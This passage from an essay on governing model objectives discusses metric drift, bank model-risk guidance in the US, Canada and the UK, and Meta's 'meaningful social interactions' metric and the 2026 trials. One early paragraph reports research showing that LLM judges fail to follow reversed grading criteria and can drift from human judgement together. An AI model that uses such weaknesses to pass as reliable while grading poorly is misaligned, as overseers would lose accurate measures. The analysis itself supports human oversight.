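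If the company deliberately changes its definition of "solved", it should grade at least one month's sample under both definitions. Otherwise it won't be able to compare this year with last year. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language-model training, where an apparent improvement may come from a new marking scheme rather than a better model. Some systems keep a core of shared criteria and let the others vary, but there is little agreement on how to decide which criteria belong in the core.

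A language model could grade every ticket instead of 200, but it may fail to follow a change in the standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the meaning of the grading criteria and leaving the answers as they were. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A separate language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been clumsy, although the researchers checked them by hand. Adding more automated judges doesn't solve the problem because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns, they can agree with each other while moving away from human judgement. A company that uses an automated judge should keep the monthly human audit and test the judge against it whenever the definition changes.

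### Which faults a monitor can find

Monitoring is best suited to detecting drift. Software can compare this month's inputs with last month's without anyone knowing the right answers, and an operations team can respond to an alert by calling in the data scientists. To learn whether predictions have become less accurate, the team also needs the true outcomes, which may arrive late. A lender, for example, has to wait to see which borrowers default.

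A monitor can also detect a failing proxy, provided that someone has defined the real outcome and pays for regular samples of it. Choosing a better proxy takes judgement, because each candidate has drawbacks and misses some aspects of the outcome.

Monitors are much less useful when a proxy was wrong from the beginning. Many alerts compare a system with its own past, usually a baseline from around launch. The US health-care algorithm would have passed such a test every year, because the gap between cost and need existed at launch. An audit should therefore start before launch and include an absolute limit, such as the 80% for solved tickets, as well as a comparison with earlier months.

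A changed goal, such as the new policy on customers who ask about cancelling, may not show up in the data. Someone has to tell the metric owner about the decision, and a review scheduled for a set date is the fallback if nobody does.

Auditors may still notice early signs that what an organisation wants is changing. If several of them want to fail conversations that meet the written definition of "solved", the definition may no longer match what it wants. In a normal audit they would probably suppress that reaction to stay consistent, like the participant who marked an output as bad while thinking it was fine. The audit form could include a separate box to tick for conversations that meet the definition but seem wrong. Operations staff could count the ticks and call a review when the number rises. The metric owner would then have to decide whether the auditors had misunderstood the goal or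 the goal had changed.

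## The case for independent reviewers

A metric owner who gets a warning from the auditors must still decide what it means, and may favor one answer. After a year of releasing cheaper versions, the support assistant's product manager would prefer to conclude that the auditors had become too strict. Supporters of independent review want someone with no stake in that conclusion to check it.

Advocates of independent review argue that the people who build a model or profit from it should not be the only ones to judge whether it still suits its purpose. They don't usually want to take the metric away from its owner. Banking has the most developed practice of independent review, and US regulators have issued guidance on validating banks' models since at least 2000.

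### Why users may not question a model that favours them

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, made the argument most fully in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), widely known as SR 11-7. Both regulators saw some value in having the managers who use a model challenge it, because a manager who dislikes a result can force the developers to justify their assumptions.

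Managers can't always be relied on to question the models they use. They may say nothing if a model hardly affects their results, if correcting it would hurt their line of business, or if any change looks expensive. When they do examine a model, they tend to look at the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay. They are also less likely to question a result that favours them, and may take good results as a sign that the model is safe.

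This one-sidedness can build up. Suppose a model has ten errors that make a department look worse and ten that make it look better, and its managers find eight of the unfavourable errors but only two of the favourable ones. Eight of the ten remaining errors then make the department look better. A head of support, for example, would soon question an assistant that closed too few tickets, but has little reason to question one that closes many at low cost.

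The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it was found valid. They considered developers an important source of information but did not trust them to judge their own work. Developers could run some of the tests if an independent person critically reviewed the work and ran further checks. To encourage honest validation, the agencies suggested separate reporting lines and pay that depends on the quality of the validation.

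The case for independent reviewers is an argument about incentives, based on regulators' experience of supervising banks. The regulators published no figures on how many faults users miss or independent validators find.

### What the 2026 guidance says

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter version, SR 26-2, which leaves more decisions to each bank. Model development still starts with a clear statement of purpose, which developers use to choose data, methods and tests. A reviewer can later compare that statement with how the bank uses the model. If a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the regulators advise it to consider further analysis of the new use.

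Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and a reviewer can have one without the others. A data scientist from a neighbouring team may understand the support assistant well but report to the same manager as its developers. The researchers who exposed the problem with the US health-care algorithm had expertise and independence, but only the manufacturer could change the label.

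Standing is the hardest of the three to see on an organisation chart. The 2011 text suggested looking for cases where validation had actually led the bank to change a model or how it was used. Any company could count such cases. If a review group has approved forty models in a row without conditions, the models may all have been excellent, but the group may also lack influence.

Reviewers also carry out *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. The Federal Reserve wants this comparison to assess performance "relative to model objectives and business use". The support assistant's business use is solving customers' problems, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for the audit of solved tickets as well as the closure rate.

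Banks should name who is responsible for each stage and deal with conflicts of interest, such as those between developers and validators. Internal auditors then check whether this whole arrangement works, without repeating the validation.

The older and newer versions differ most on how much they specify.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review each model at least once a year; full validation at some fixed interval is good practice | Timing varies with the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
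| Ownership | Business units generally answer for the model risk in their strategies; a model owner is accountable for use and performance | Individuals have clear responsibility for key activities; the bank decides who they are |
| Independence | Validators are generally separate from developers and users, with explicit authority to challenge both | Reviewers are independent enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
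| Power to act | Control staff can restrict a model's use; the bank rejects a model with faults too severe to fix | Reviewers have the standing to bring about change |

The 2011 arrangement made the business side the owner, which supporters of the product manager would also do. It then gave other people the authority to examine the owner's decisions and restrict the model.

The yearly review was also less demanding than it sounds. The reviewer had to determine whether a model was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient, and could simply confirm earlier work. Even so, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, reports complaints that the old version was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency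 had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

Flexible timing makes sense for a stable, low-risk model, but it removes a fixed date on which a review would happen without anyone having to justify it. Under the new approach, a bank may decide that a model is immaterial and do little more than monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. If the bank's goal then changes, the performance data may not show it.

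In 2011, regulators defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, but their 2026 definition covers only adverse financial consequences. A support assistant that leaves 2,800 customers a month without an answer might cost a large bank very little, so the bank could rate it as immaterial however badly those customers fare.

### How far the US guidance reaches

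SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

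The most important exclusion from SR 26-2 for newer products is generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that ran the support assistant on a language model would find no guidance there on reviewing the assistant. The regulators say only that the bank's general risk management should determine the controls.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing a framework that fitted language models badly but objects to leaving nothing in its place. It also doubts that banks can treat the new text as optional. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had issued it as guidance.

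US examiners kept asking about AI in the meantime. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were relying partly on existing model risk practices to assess the answers.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements and has 16 components under six headings, the first of which is purpose. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that most of the framework's language is permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

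The National Law Review describes the practical concern under "purpose" as what the bank has authorised a system to do and what happens if the system goes further. That is a sensible question about an agent that can move money, but it would not expose the support assistant's fault, because the company authorised the assistant to close tickets.

### Roles in Canada and the UK

Regulators in Canada and the UK divide the work more explicitly. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, does so in *Guideline E-23* (2025). The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, does so in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23.

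| Role | Canada (E-23) | UK (SS1/23) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets out why the institution needs the model; coordinates its development, deployment and monitoring | Is accountable for the model's development, implementation and use, and for keeping performance within expectations |
| Developer | Designs, builds, evaluates and documents the model | Does the same |
| User | Relies on the outputs for business decisions | Does the same, and typically identifies the business reason for a new model or a change |
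| Reviewer | Checks soundness and performance; may advise on whether the model suits a purpose | Gives an unbiased opinion on whether the model suits its intended use; recommends whether to approve it |
| Approver | A person, unit or committee with authority to allow the model's use | A person or committee that also ensures that the owner acts on the reviewers' recommendations |
| Senior leader | Senior management defines the roles and provides qualified staff | A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework |

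E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027, and will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions. It covers AI and machine learning and, unlike the US guidance, does not exclude generative systems. SS1/23 has applied since May 17, 2024, to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. In April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a notice of minor amendments, clarified that complying with SS1/23 is not a condition of getting that permission, and that a firm has 12 months to comply after first receiving it. These firms must now also assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23.

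Both regulators separate reviewing from approving, so a reviewer can write a critical report and leave the approver to weigh the business cost of withdrawing the model. OSFI allows a model with known weaknesses to be approved if there are compensating measures or if the people involved justify using it anyway. The business can therefore overrule a reviewer, but somebody has to explain the decision.

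Neither regulator asks reviewers to set the goal. In Canada the owner writes the rationale, and in the UK the user typically explains why a model needs to change. Reviewers can then ask whether that explanation still holds. Of the five rights and duties, reviewers help watch the fit and can trigger action, while the business side keeps the right to define the goal.

### Whether validation questions the objective

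Validators can be independent and thorough and still take the objective for granted. The PRA wants every model to have a statement of purpose and "design objectives" for its developers to test against. A footnote defines these objectives as performance targets, such as accuracy, stability or the ability to separate good borrowers from bad ones. A validator who tests only against such targets does not check whether the label is the right outcome to predict.

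The US health-care algorithm would have passed a comparison of predicted and actual costs, but not a review of whether predicted cost was a good way to choose patients with complex needs. The American wording on outcomes analysis allows either check, since cost was the model's objective and choosing patients was its use.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC required developers to identify, justify and document any proxies in their data, which gave reviewers another basis for challenging them. A reviewer could have asked the algorithm's developers to justify using cost as a proxy for need. The 2026 text does not repeat that requirement, though reviewers are still supposed to examine key modelling choices and assumptions.

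OSFI, Canada's federal financial regulator, comes closer to calling for a review of what an institution wants from a model. A review may cover the model's purpose, and the institution should modify, replace or retire models that no longer suit it as its needs change. But OSFI's list of events that should prompt a review omits a change in what the institution wants. The list covers a new model, a modification, poor performance, a significant change in data and a scheduled date. A change in what the institution wants does appear later, as a reason to retire a model, but by then someone must already have noticed it. A company borrowing the list could easily add this change as a reason for review.

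In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the objective a system maximises expresses what the institution wants, so it needs the same review, approval and version control as any other risk policy. Their example is a model that decides whether to approve payments.

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *F* the cost of approving a fraudulent payment and *D* the cost of declining a genuine one. On average, approving costs *p* × *F* and declining costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. The bank therefore keeps its expected cost lowest by declining when

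*p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*)

Suppose an average fraud costs $200 and the bank values the harm of a wrongly declined payment at $5. It should then decline any payment with more than a 2.4% chance of being fraudulent. If the true harm is $50, because some of these customers leave, the threshold should be 20%. A bank using the $5 estimate would decline a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, even though it should approve it.

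The predicted probabilities are the same in both cases. A validator could confirm that 10% of such payments are fraudulent without noticing that the bank had undervalued its customers. Aldridge and Krawciw think this is common, because fraud losses show up quickly in the accounts while the harm from wrongful declines is delayed and spread out. They want someone outside the team responsible for accuracy to approve the two costs before launch and at every retraining. They also want a check on whether wrongful declines fall more heavily on protected groups.

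Reviewers can also learn about the objective from *overrides*, cases in which staff ignore or change a model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides as a sign that a model might need rebuilding if they were frequent or consistently improved the results. Orrick notes that the 2026 guidance no longer discusses overrides in detail. The PRA wants firms to ask whether repeated adjustments for the same problem point to a flaw in the design. Software teams make such adjustments too, as when the cloud-computing company reserved resources for hospitals and left its metric unchanged. A reviewer who collects a year of these exceptions may see a change in priorities that nobody announced.

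### Reviewers' knowledge of the field

The people furthest from a model have the least reason to defend it, but they also tend to be less familiar with it and may not recognise a bad proxy. The 2011 guidance called for validators with "a significant degree of familiarity" with the line of business, and the PRA asks for sufficient familiarity. In discussing validation, the 2026 guidance mentions technical knowledge and modelling expertise but leaves business context mainly to the model's users.

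This could be a serious loss for questions about the objective. Checking the support assistant's code takes a data scientist, but the person most likely to object to the two-day rule is a support agent who talks to the customers who gave up. In health care, it might be a nurse who knows which patients miss appointments because they can't get a lift.

OSFI recommends a team with a wide range of expertise, including legal and ethics staff where appropriate. That seems better than looking for one reviewer who knows everything. But specialists can each end up checking only their own part, so someone also has to ask whether the model's objective is still the right one.

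An organisation that hires outside reviewers still needs in-house expertise. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that outside reviewers take time to understand a bank's data and systems, and wanted a named employee who could understand and evaluate the reviewers' findings. The same need arises with a model bought from a vendor, who may withhold the details a reviewer would most like to see.

### What changes between reviews

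Aldridge and Krawciw also criticise the timing of validation. They argue that traditional practice assumes a validated model will behave consistently until the next review, whereas a system that keeps retraining may not. In their hypothetical example, a hedge fund's trading model retrains every month and depends on a vendor's language model. A year after validation, the fund's model has changed a dozen times, and the vendor may have changed the language model too.

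The criticism is fair for a company that relies only on the yearly review, but bank regulators have never recommended that. The 2011 guidance called for monitoring from the first day of use and for validation of material changes. OSFI tells institutions to plan for models that reset their own parameters. The evidence for the paper's wider claims is also uneven. Its figure that 88% of finance professionals lack an operational governance framework for agentic AI comes from an informal LinkedIn poll. A count of regulatory filings is stronger evidence. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 disclosed a formal governance policy, though others may have one they didn't disclose.

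A harder problem is a series of changes that are each too small to need a review. Suppose the support assistant's team releases a version every month, and the share of closed tickets that are solved falls 2.5 percentage points with each release. If reviewers look only at versions at least 5 points worse than the previous one, they will review none of them, even as the share falls from 90% to 60%. If they instead compare each version with the last one they approved, the second release will trigger a review.

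Under a similar PRA rule, firms whose models adapt by themselves should test changes that become material over time by comparing the outputs before and after with actual outcomes. The same rule would suit products that people update often. A sample of 200 tickets is too small to detect a 5-point difference reliably, so the company would need larger audits or have to accept a later warning.

The goal can also change between reviews, and more frequent technical tests wouldn't reveal that. The owner has to tell the reviewers about a new policy, or the reviewers have to ask.

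### The cost of waiting

The complaints about SR 11-7 suggest that review can become a burden, but they come mostly from the industry that had to follow the guidance. Orrick says banks invested heavily in regular validation, documentation and separate organisational structures. American Banker says uncertainty over how to apply the old guidance to language models was slowing "thoughtful deployment". Neither gives a figure for the delay or for the harm that review prevented.

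Judging whether independent review is worthwhile requires comparing the improvements it delays with the harm it prevents. As a rough example, suppose review delays each release of the support assistant by two weeks, and a good release would solve 100 more tickets a month. Each delay then means about 50 fewer solved tickets. If 7,000 tickets are closed each month, a bad release that lowers the share solved by 2.5 percentage points means 175 fewer solved tickets a month, or 1,050 if nobody notices for six months. Leaving aside staff time, review is worthwhile if it stops at least one bad release that would have gone unnoticed for that long for every 21 good ones it delays.

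The result depends mainly on what the reviewers examine. If they see only the closure rate, they won't stop any of the bad releases, and the delay will achieve nothing. If the company already audits solved tickets every month, it will notice a bad version sooner, so a review before release is less useful.

Regulators limit the delay by matching the effort to the risk. OSFI bases the frequency and depth of review on a model's risk rating, and the PRA bases them on a tier that reflects the model's importance and complexity. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation, with closer monitoring or limits on its use in the meantime. That exception could become permanent without an end date. In 2011, the regulators suggested deadlines for completing the validation.

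### A review board outside banking

Companies and hospitals without a validation department like a bank's can have a model review board revisit their systems' objectives and metrics. Obermeyer and Nissan's team recommend a similar arrangement for health-care algorithms, with a steward and a committee.

The table adapts the bank rules to the support assistant. The right-hand column is illustrative.

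| Question | Bank practice | Board for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | A committee or senior managers approve models, after a separate reviewer reports | The head of another department, a data scientist who did not build the assistant, a support agent, a complaints manager and a lawyer |
| What do they see? | The model's purpose, limits, test results and the reviewer's recommendation | The register entry, audits of solved tickets for each version, a list of exceptions, and 20 random conversations that closed through silence |
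| When does the model return? | After material changes or poor performance, and at intervals that depend on risk | Once a year, after any change of support policy, when the metric owner leaves, or when small changes add up to 5 points |
| Can they stop it? | Depending on the bank, they can reject it, restrict it or attach conditions | They can restore the last approved version; the owner can appeal to a named executive, who must give reasons in writing |

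The board gets the 20 conversations because if it saw only summaries, it would depend on whoever chose the numbers. The closure rate would look good in a summary, but a support agent reading conversations in which customers received a link and never wrote back would probably ask why the company counts those as successes.

The board should leave the choice of a replacement metric to the product manager and the data scientist. If it chose the metric itself, it would have a stake in it and would be less able to judge it a year later. It could give the owner a finding, such as "closure no longer shows that customers got help", and a date by which to propose something better. The board would then judge whether the reasons for the proposal are good enough.

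Of the reviewers' powers, the power to restore an earlier version is the most likely to be granted formally but be unusable in practice. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that reviewers get their influence from explicit authority, their stature in the organisation, and "commitment and support from higher levels of management". The PRA wants validators to have access to the board of directors so that they can raise concerns quickly. The support assistant's review board would need such backing if it wanted to withdraw a version that had cut costs and the executive hearing the appeal had promised those savings.

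## The case for senior leadership, and what happened at Meta

An executive who hears the review board's appeal has to choose between the promised savings and the customers who went without help. Supporters of senior leadership think senior leaders should make such choices, because only they can trade one company goal against another. Anyone may notice that a metric no longer serves customers, but correcting it often means giving up money or growth that someone else has promised to deliver.

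Suppose that bringing back the support assistant's launch version would solve 2,100 more tickets a month and cost an extra $21,000 to run, or $10 per ticket. If one in 20 customers with an unsolved problem leaves, and each departure costs the company $300, solving a ticket saves $15 on average. The company would gain overall, but the $10 comes out of the support budget and the $15 appears in another department's sales figures. A head of support who has to cut costs would therefore probably refuse. An executive in charge of both departments could approve the change and raise the support budget to match.

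Leaders can also change the targets everyone else works towards. A product manager who doubts a target still has to meet it until the person who set it agrees to change it. This may be why the UK's bank regulator makes a named senior manager accountable for a bank's whole approach to models, and why Obermeyer and Nissan's team wanted the steward of health-care algorithms to come from top management.

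### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of top management

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI, supports part of this case. It requires top management to make sure the organisation has "AI objectives" that fit its strategy, to assign responsibilities, and to review the whole AI management system at planned intervals. The review has to cover changes in the organisation's circumstances and in what customers, regulators and other interested parties expect, so a changed goal could come up in the review even if every monitor looked normal.

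Under the standard, leaders don't have to write the objectives themselves. The organisation sets them at the relevant levels, then monitors and updates them. An AI objective in the standard is a result the organisation wants, such as fair or safe use of AI, not the quantity engineers train a model to increase. The support company's leaders could hold a review every year, confirm that they still want to treat customers fairly, and never hear about the two-day rule.

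### From time spent to "meaningful social interactions"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until 2021, is probably the best-documented case of a chief executive changing a major objective. Reporters and courts have obtained many of its internal records.

Meta used to give its teams goals for the time people spent on its apps. In a December 2015 email, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, referred to a three-year plan that included "Time – +10% for Instagram" (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, *Meta’s Zuckerberg testifies about social media’s effects on children in landmark trial*). Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, quotes a deposition in which Zuckerberg said that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals until sometime in 2017.

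In January 2018 Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz describe two reasons for the change. In public, he cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

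Memos and training videos also gave staff a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Some at the company feared that users might eventually leave. The new goal therefore had to serve both well-being and engagement, and a metric could serve one but not the other.

In the announcement *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, promised to favour posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments", such as a friend asking for advice or a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. He foresaw one way to game the metric, and said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. He did not mention that people also have long discussions when they are angry.

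So far, the Meta case supports making senior leadership responsible. A product manager with a target for time spent could hardly have proposed a change expected to reduce it, but Zuckerberg could propose one and redirect every team at once.

### How the points ranked posts

Facebook's new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave each kind of response a number of points. Hagey and Horwitz list them:

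| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranking system also used "downstream MSI", the predicted comments and shares as a post passed along a chain of reshares.

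The example below compares two posts that could fill the same place in a feed, using the responses expected for every 1,000 people who see each one. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the multipliers.

| Expected responses | Friend's family photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 150 × 1 = 150 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| Reactions and plain reshares | 20 × 5 = 100 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
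| Significant comments | 10 × 30 = 300 | 8 × 30 = 240 |
| Points without downstream MSI | 550 | 490 |
| Comments further down the chain | 0 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| Total | 550 | 790 |

The photo gets more points from the people who see it first, but the political post scores higher overall because of the arguments it is likely to start elsewhere. Thirty congratulations and thirty insults would earn the same points. A multiplier of 1.5 for friends would put the photo ahead, so the outcome depends heavily on details that Hagey and Horwitz's account does not include.

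### Warnings, and a fix for some content

Facebook's tests in August 2018 went much as the company had hoped. Time spent was down, comments were falling more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, users also found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

But data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but a team of Facebook data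 scientists took his complaint seriously and warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. This estimate shows how the metric changed incentives for people who post, but not how it affected voters. The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

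In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI only for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this helped to limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of content. In a memo to colleagues about the meeting, she reported Zuckerberg's response: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

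If her account is accurate, the company was using MSI to judge a proposal to correct MSI. In the example above, dropping downstream MSI puts the family photo first, and the points earned from the top spot in the feed fall 30%, from 790 to 550. If the lost comments were mostly quarrels among strangers, the integrity team would count the drop as a success, but under the launch rule it would be a reason to reject the change. Repeating the 2018 user surveys would have been a better test because the surveys did not depend on the points.

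Zuckerberg may still have had reason to be cautious, because MSI counted friendly conversations as well as quarrels, and a broad change could have reduced both. But a short test of engagement might have misled him. Early results can reverse, as they did in Facebook's experiment with clickbait penalties, and an early loss of engagement from Stepanov's proposal might have turned into a gain.

In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after that meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the reporters that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. He also defended the company's general approach, arguing that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and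 reduce the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's point is a fair reply to people who blame the ranking for political division in general, but it does not address the employees' narrower complaint that the metric was not producing the kind of interaction Zuckerberg had promised.

### Meta's answers to the Senate

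In April 2021 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how social media algorithms affect public debate. Senator Coons then asked Meta in writing how it sets its metrics and balances them against each other. Meta (2023) answered almost two years later.

Coons asked how Meta resolves tensions between its main goal metrics and its "integrity metrics", and who makes those decisions. Meta did not name a person, role or committee. It replied that its goal-setting process was designed to build the best app over the long term, and that safety and security were an important part of an app's overall health.

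The senator also asked which teams were responsible for the effect of ranking on misinformation. Meta answered that the work was "not centralized within one team" and involved content reviewers, a central integrity team, engineers, operations staff and policy staff. A company can reasonably divide such a large job among teams and still name someone to decide when their aims conflict.

Meta also described an "Integrity Review", in which staff from several functions examine many proposed changes before launch. This resembles a model review board, but it starts with a proposed change. MSI was already in use when evidence against it began to accumulate, so nobody had to submit it for approval again.

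The best defence of MSI is in the same answers. Meta wrote that the 2018 change reduced time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value. Meta still considered the change a success because, it said, people's experience had improved. The lost hours are good evidence that Zuckerberg did not choose MSI just to keep people scrolling, but they do not show that the interactions were meaningful. Coons had asked how Meta measured a meaningful interaction and whether it had compared the metric with engagement or growth, and Meta addressed neither question in its reply.

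Companies have legal reasons to keep such answers vague, so the missing name doesn't prove that nobody was responsible. Stepanov's memo suggests that in at least one such conflict the decision was Zuckerberg's.

### Goals and milestones

Trials in 2026 made more of Meta's records public. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley alleged that Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube to addict children. When Zuckerberg testified on February 18, the argument turned to whether Instagram's teams still had goals for how much time users spent on the app.

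Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team targets for time spent on the app. In court he acknowledged that the company had once had such targets, but said he had later decided against them. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports him saying that the company had focused on "utility and value" instead. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, challenged him with internal documents. The table combines that report with Duffy, Delouya and Miracle's *Mark Zuckerberg testifies for the first time ever on social media* and Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

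| Subject | What the documents show | How the two sides interpret them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use | "Milestones" from 2022, with average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026 | Lanier: they conflict with what Zuckerberg told Congress. Zuckerberg: they are what the company expects to see "if we do good work" |
| Competition | Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, had a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent | Lanier: Meta wanted people to keep scrolling. Zuckerberg: time spent was a way to measure progress against a competitor |
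| Children | Goals to increase the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram | Lanier: Meta pursued users below its own minimum age of 13. Zuckerberg: he did not remember the context |
| Effects | A paper on "youth empathy" refers to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep | Lanier: the company knew of the harm. Zuckerberg: existing research has not shown that social media causes worse mental health |

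Lanier selected these documents to support his client's case, and the public has mostly seen short extracts. They establish that people at Meta tracked time spent, forecast it and in some cases wanted it to rise, but not that Zuckerberg ordered Instagram's teams to increase it after 2017.

The rise from 40 to 46 minutes is 15%. Instagram had 2 billion daily users by July 2026. Six more minutes for each of them would total 200 million hours a day, four times the reduction that Meta reported for Facebook in 2018.

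Zuckerberg's distinction between a goal and a milestone is reasonable in principle. A company has to forecast how much people will use its products in order to buy servers and sell advertisements. Quartz reported that he told the court he was not trying to increase use in any particular month. A forecast becomes a goal when people act to make it come true. Suppose the milestone for a year is 42 minutes of average use, and actual use reaches 41. Managers might only revise the forecast, but if they delay a safety feature because it would reduce use further, they are treating the milestone as a goal. The published extracts don't show which of these happened at Instagram.

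Zuckerberg also defended time spent as a proxy, describing a "basic assumption" that people do more of something if it is valuable to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they were addicted. "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here," Zuckerberg replied. He accepted, then, that time spent can rise for a reason unrelated to value. To find out whether that is happening, Meta would have to measure value separately, for example by asking people whether they were glad to have spent the time.

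### Verdicts and a settlement

The Los Angeles jury decided against Meta and Google on March 25, 2026. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found both companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms and found that they had failed to warn users adequately. The jury, which was not unanimous, awarded Kaley $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Meta maintained that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported its appeal in July. The verdict concerns harm to one user, and the jury did not have to decide whether a milestone is a goal.

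A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating that state's law. In a third trial, which began in Oakland, California, on August 18, four states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children and hiding the dangers. The trial ended after about a week, when Meta agreed to pay most US states up to about $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg had been due to testify. The settlement ended the chance to question him further under oath in that case.

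When Mosseri testified in Oakland, some of the questions concerned what information reaches leaders. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes messages among staff who were preparing a presentation for him about harmful content that teenagers see. The messages refer to advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would see because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known about this exchange and that it made sense for staff to check that the material was accurate. If staff did withhold data, a leader with the power to change an objective lacked evidence he might have needed to judge it.

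The same testimony covered a misleading statistic about Take a Break, a feature that suggests a pause. In 2021 Mosseri had written that more than 90% of the people who used the feature kept it switched on, but an internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it. Mosseri told the court that the feature had helped less than the company hoped, and that Meta later turned it on by default for teenagers.

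The settlement replaces some of Meta's discretion with fixed rules. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) explains that the two-hour default limit covers both apps together, and that Meta must also interrupt long sessions with pauses. The company has to give an independent auditor data on how well the pauses work. To be presumed compliant, it must also assess the pauses, consider changes, and either make the changes or document why not, a process close to a refresh of intent for one feature.

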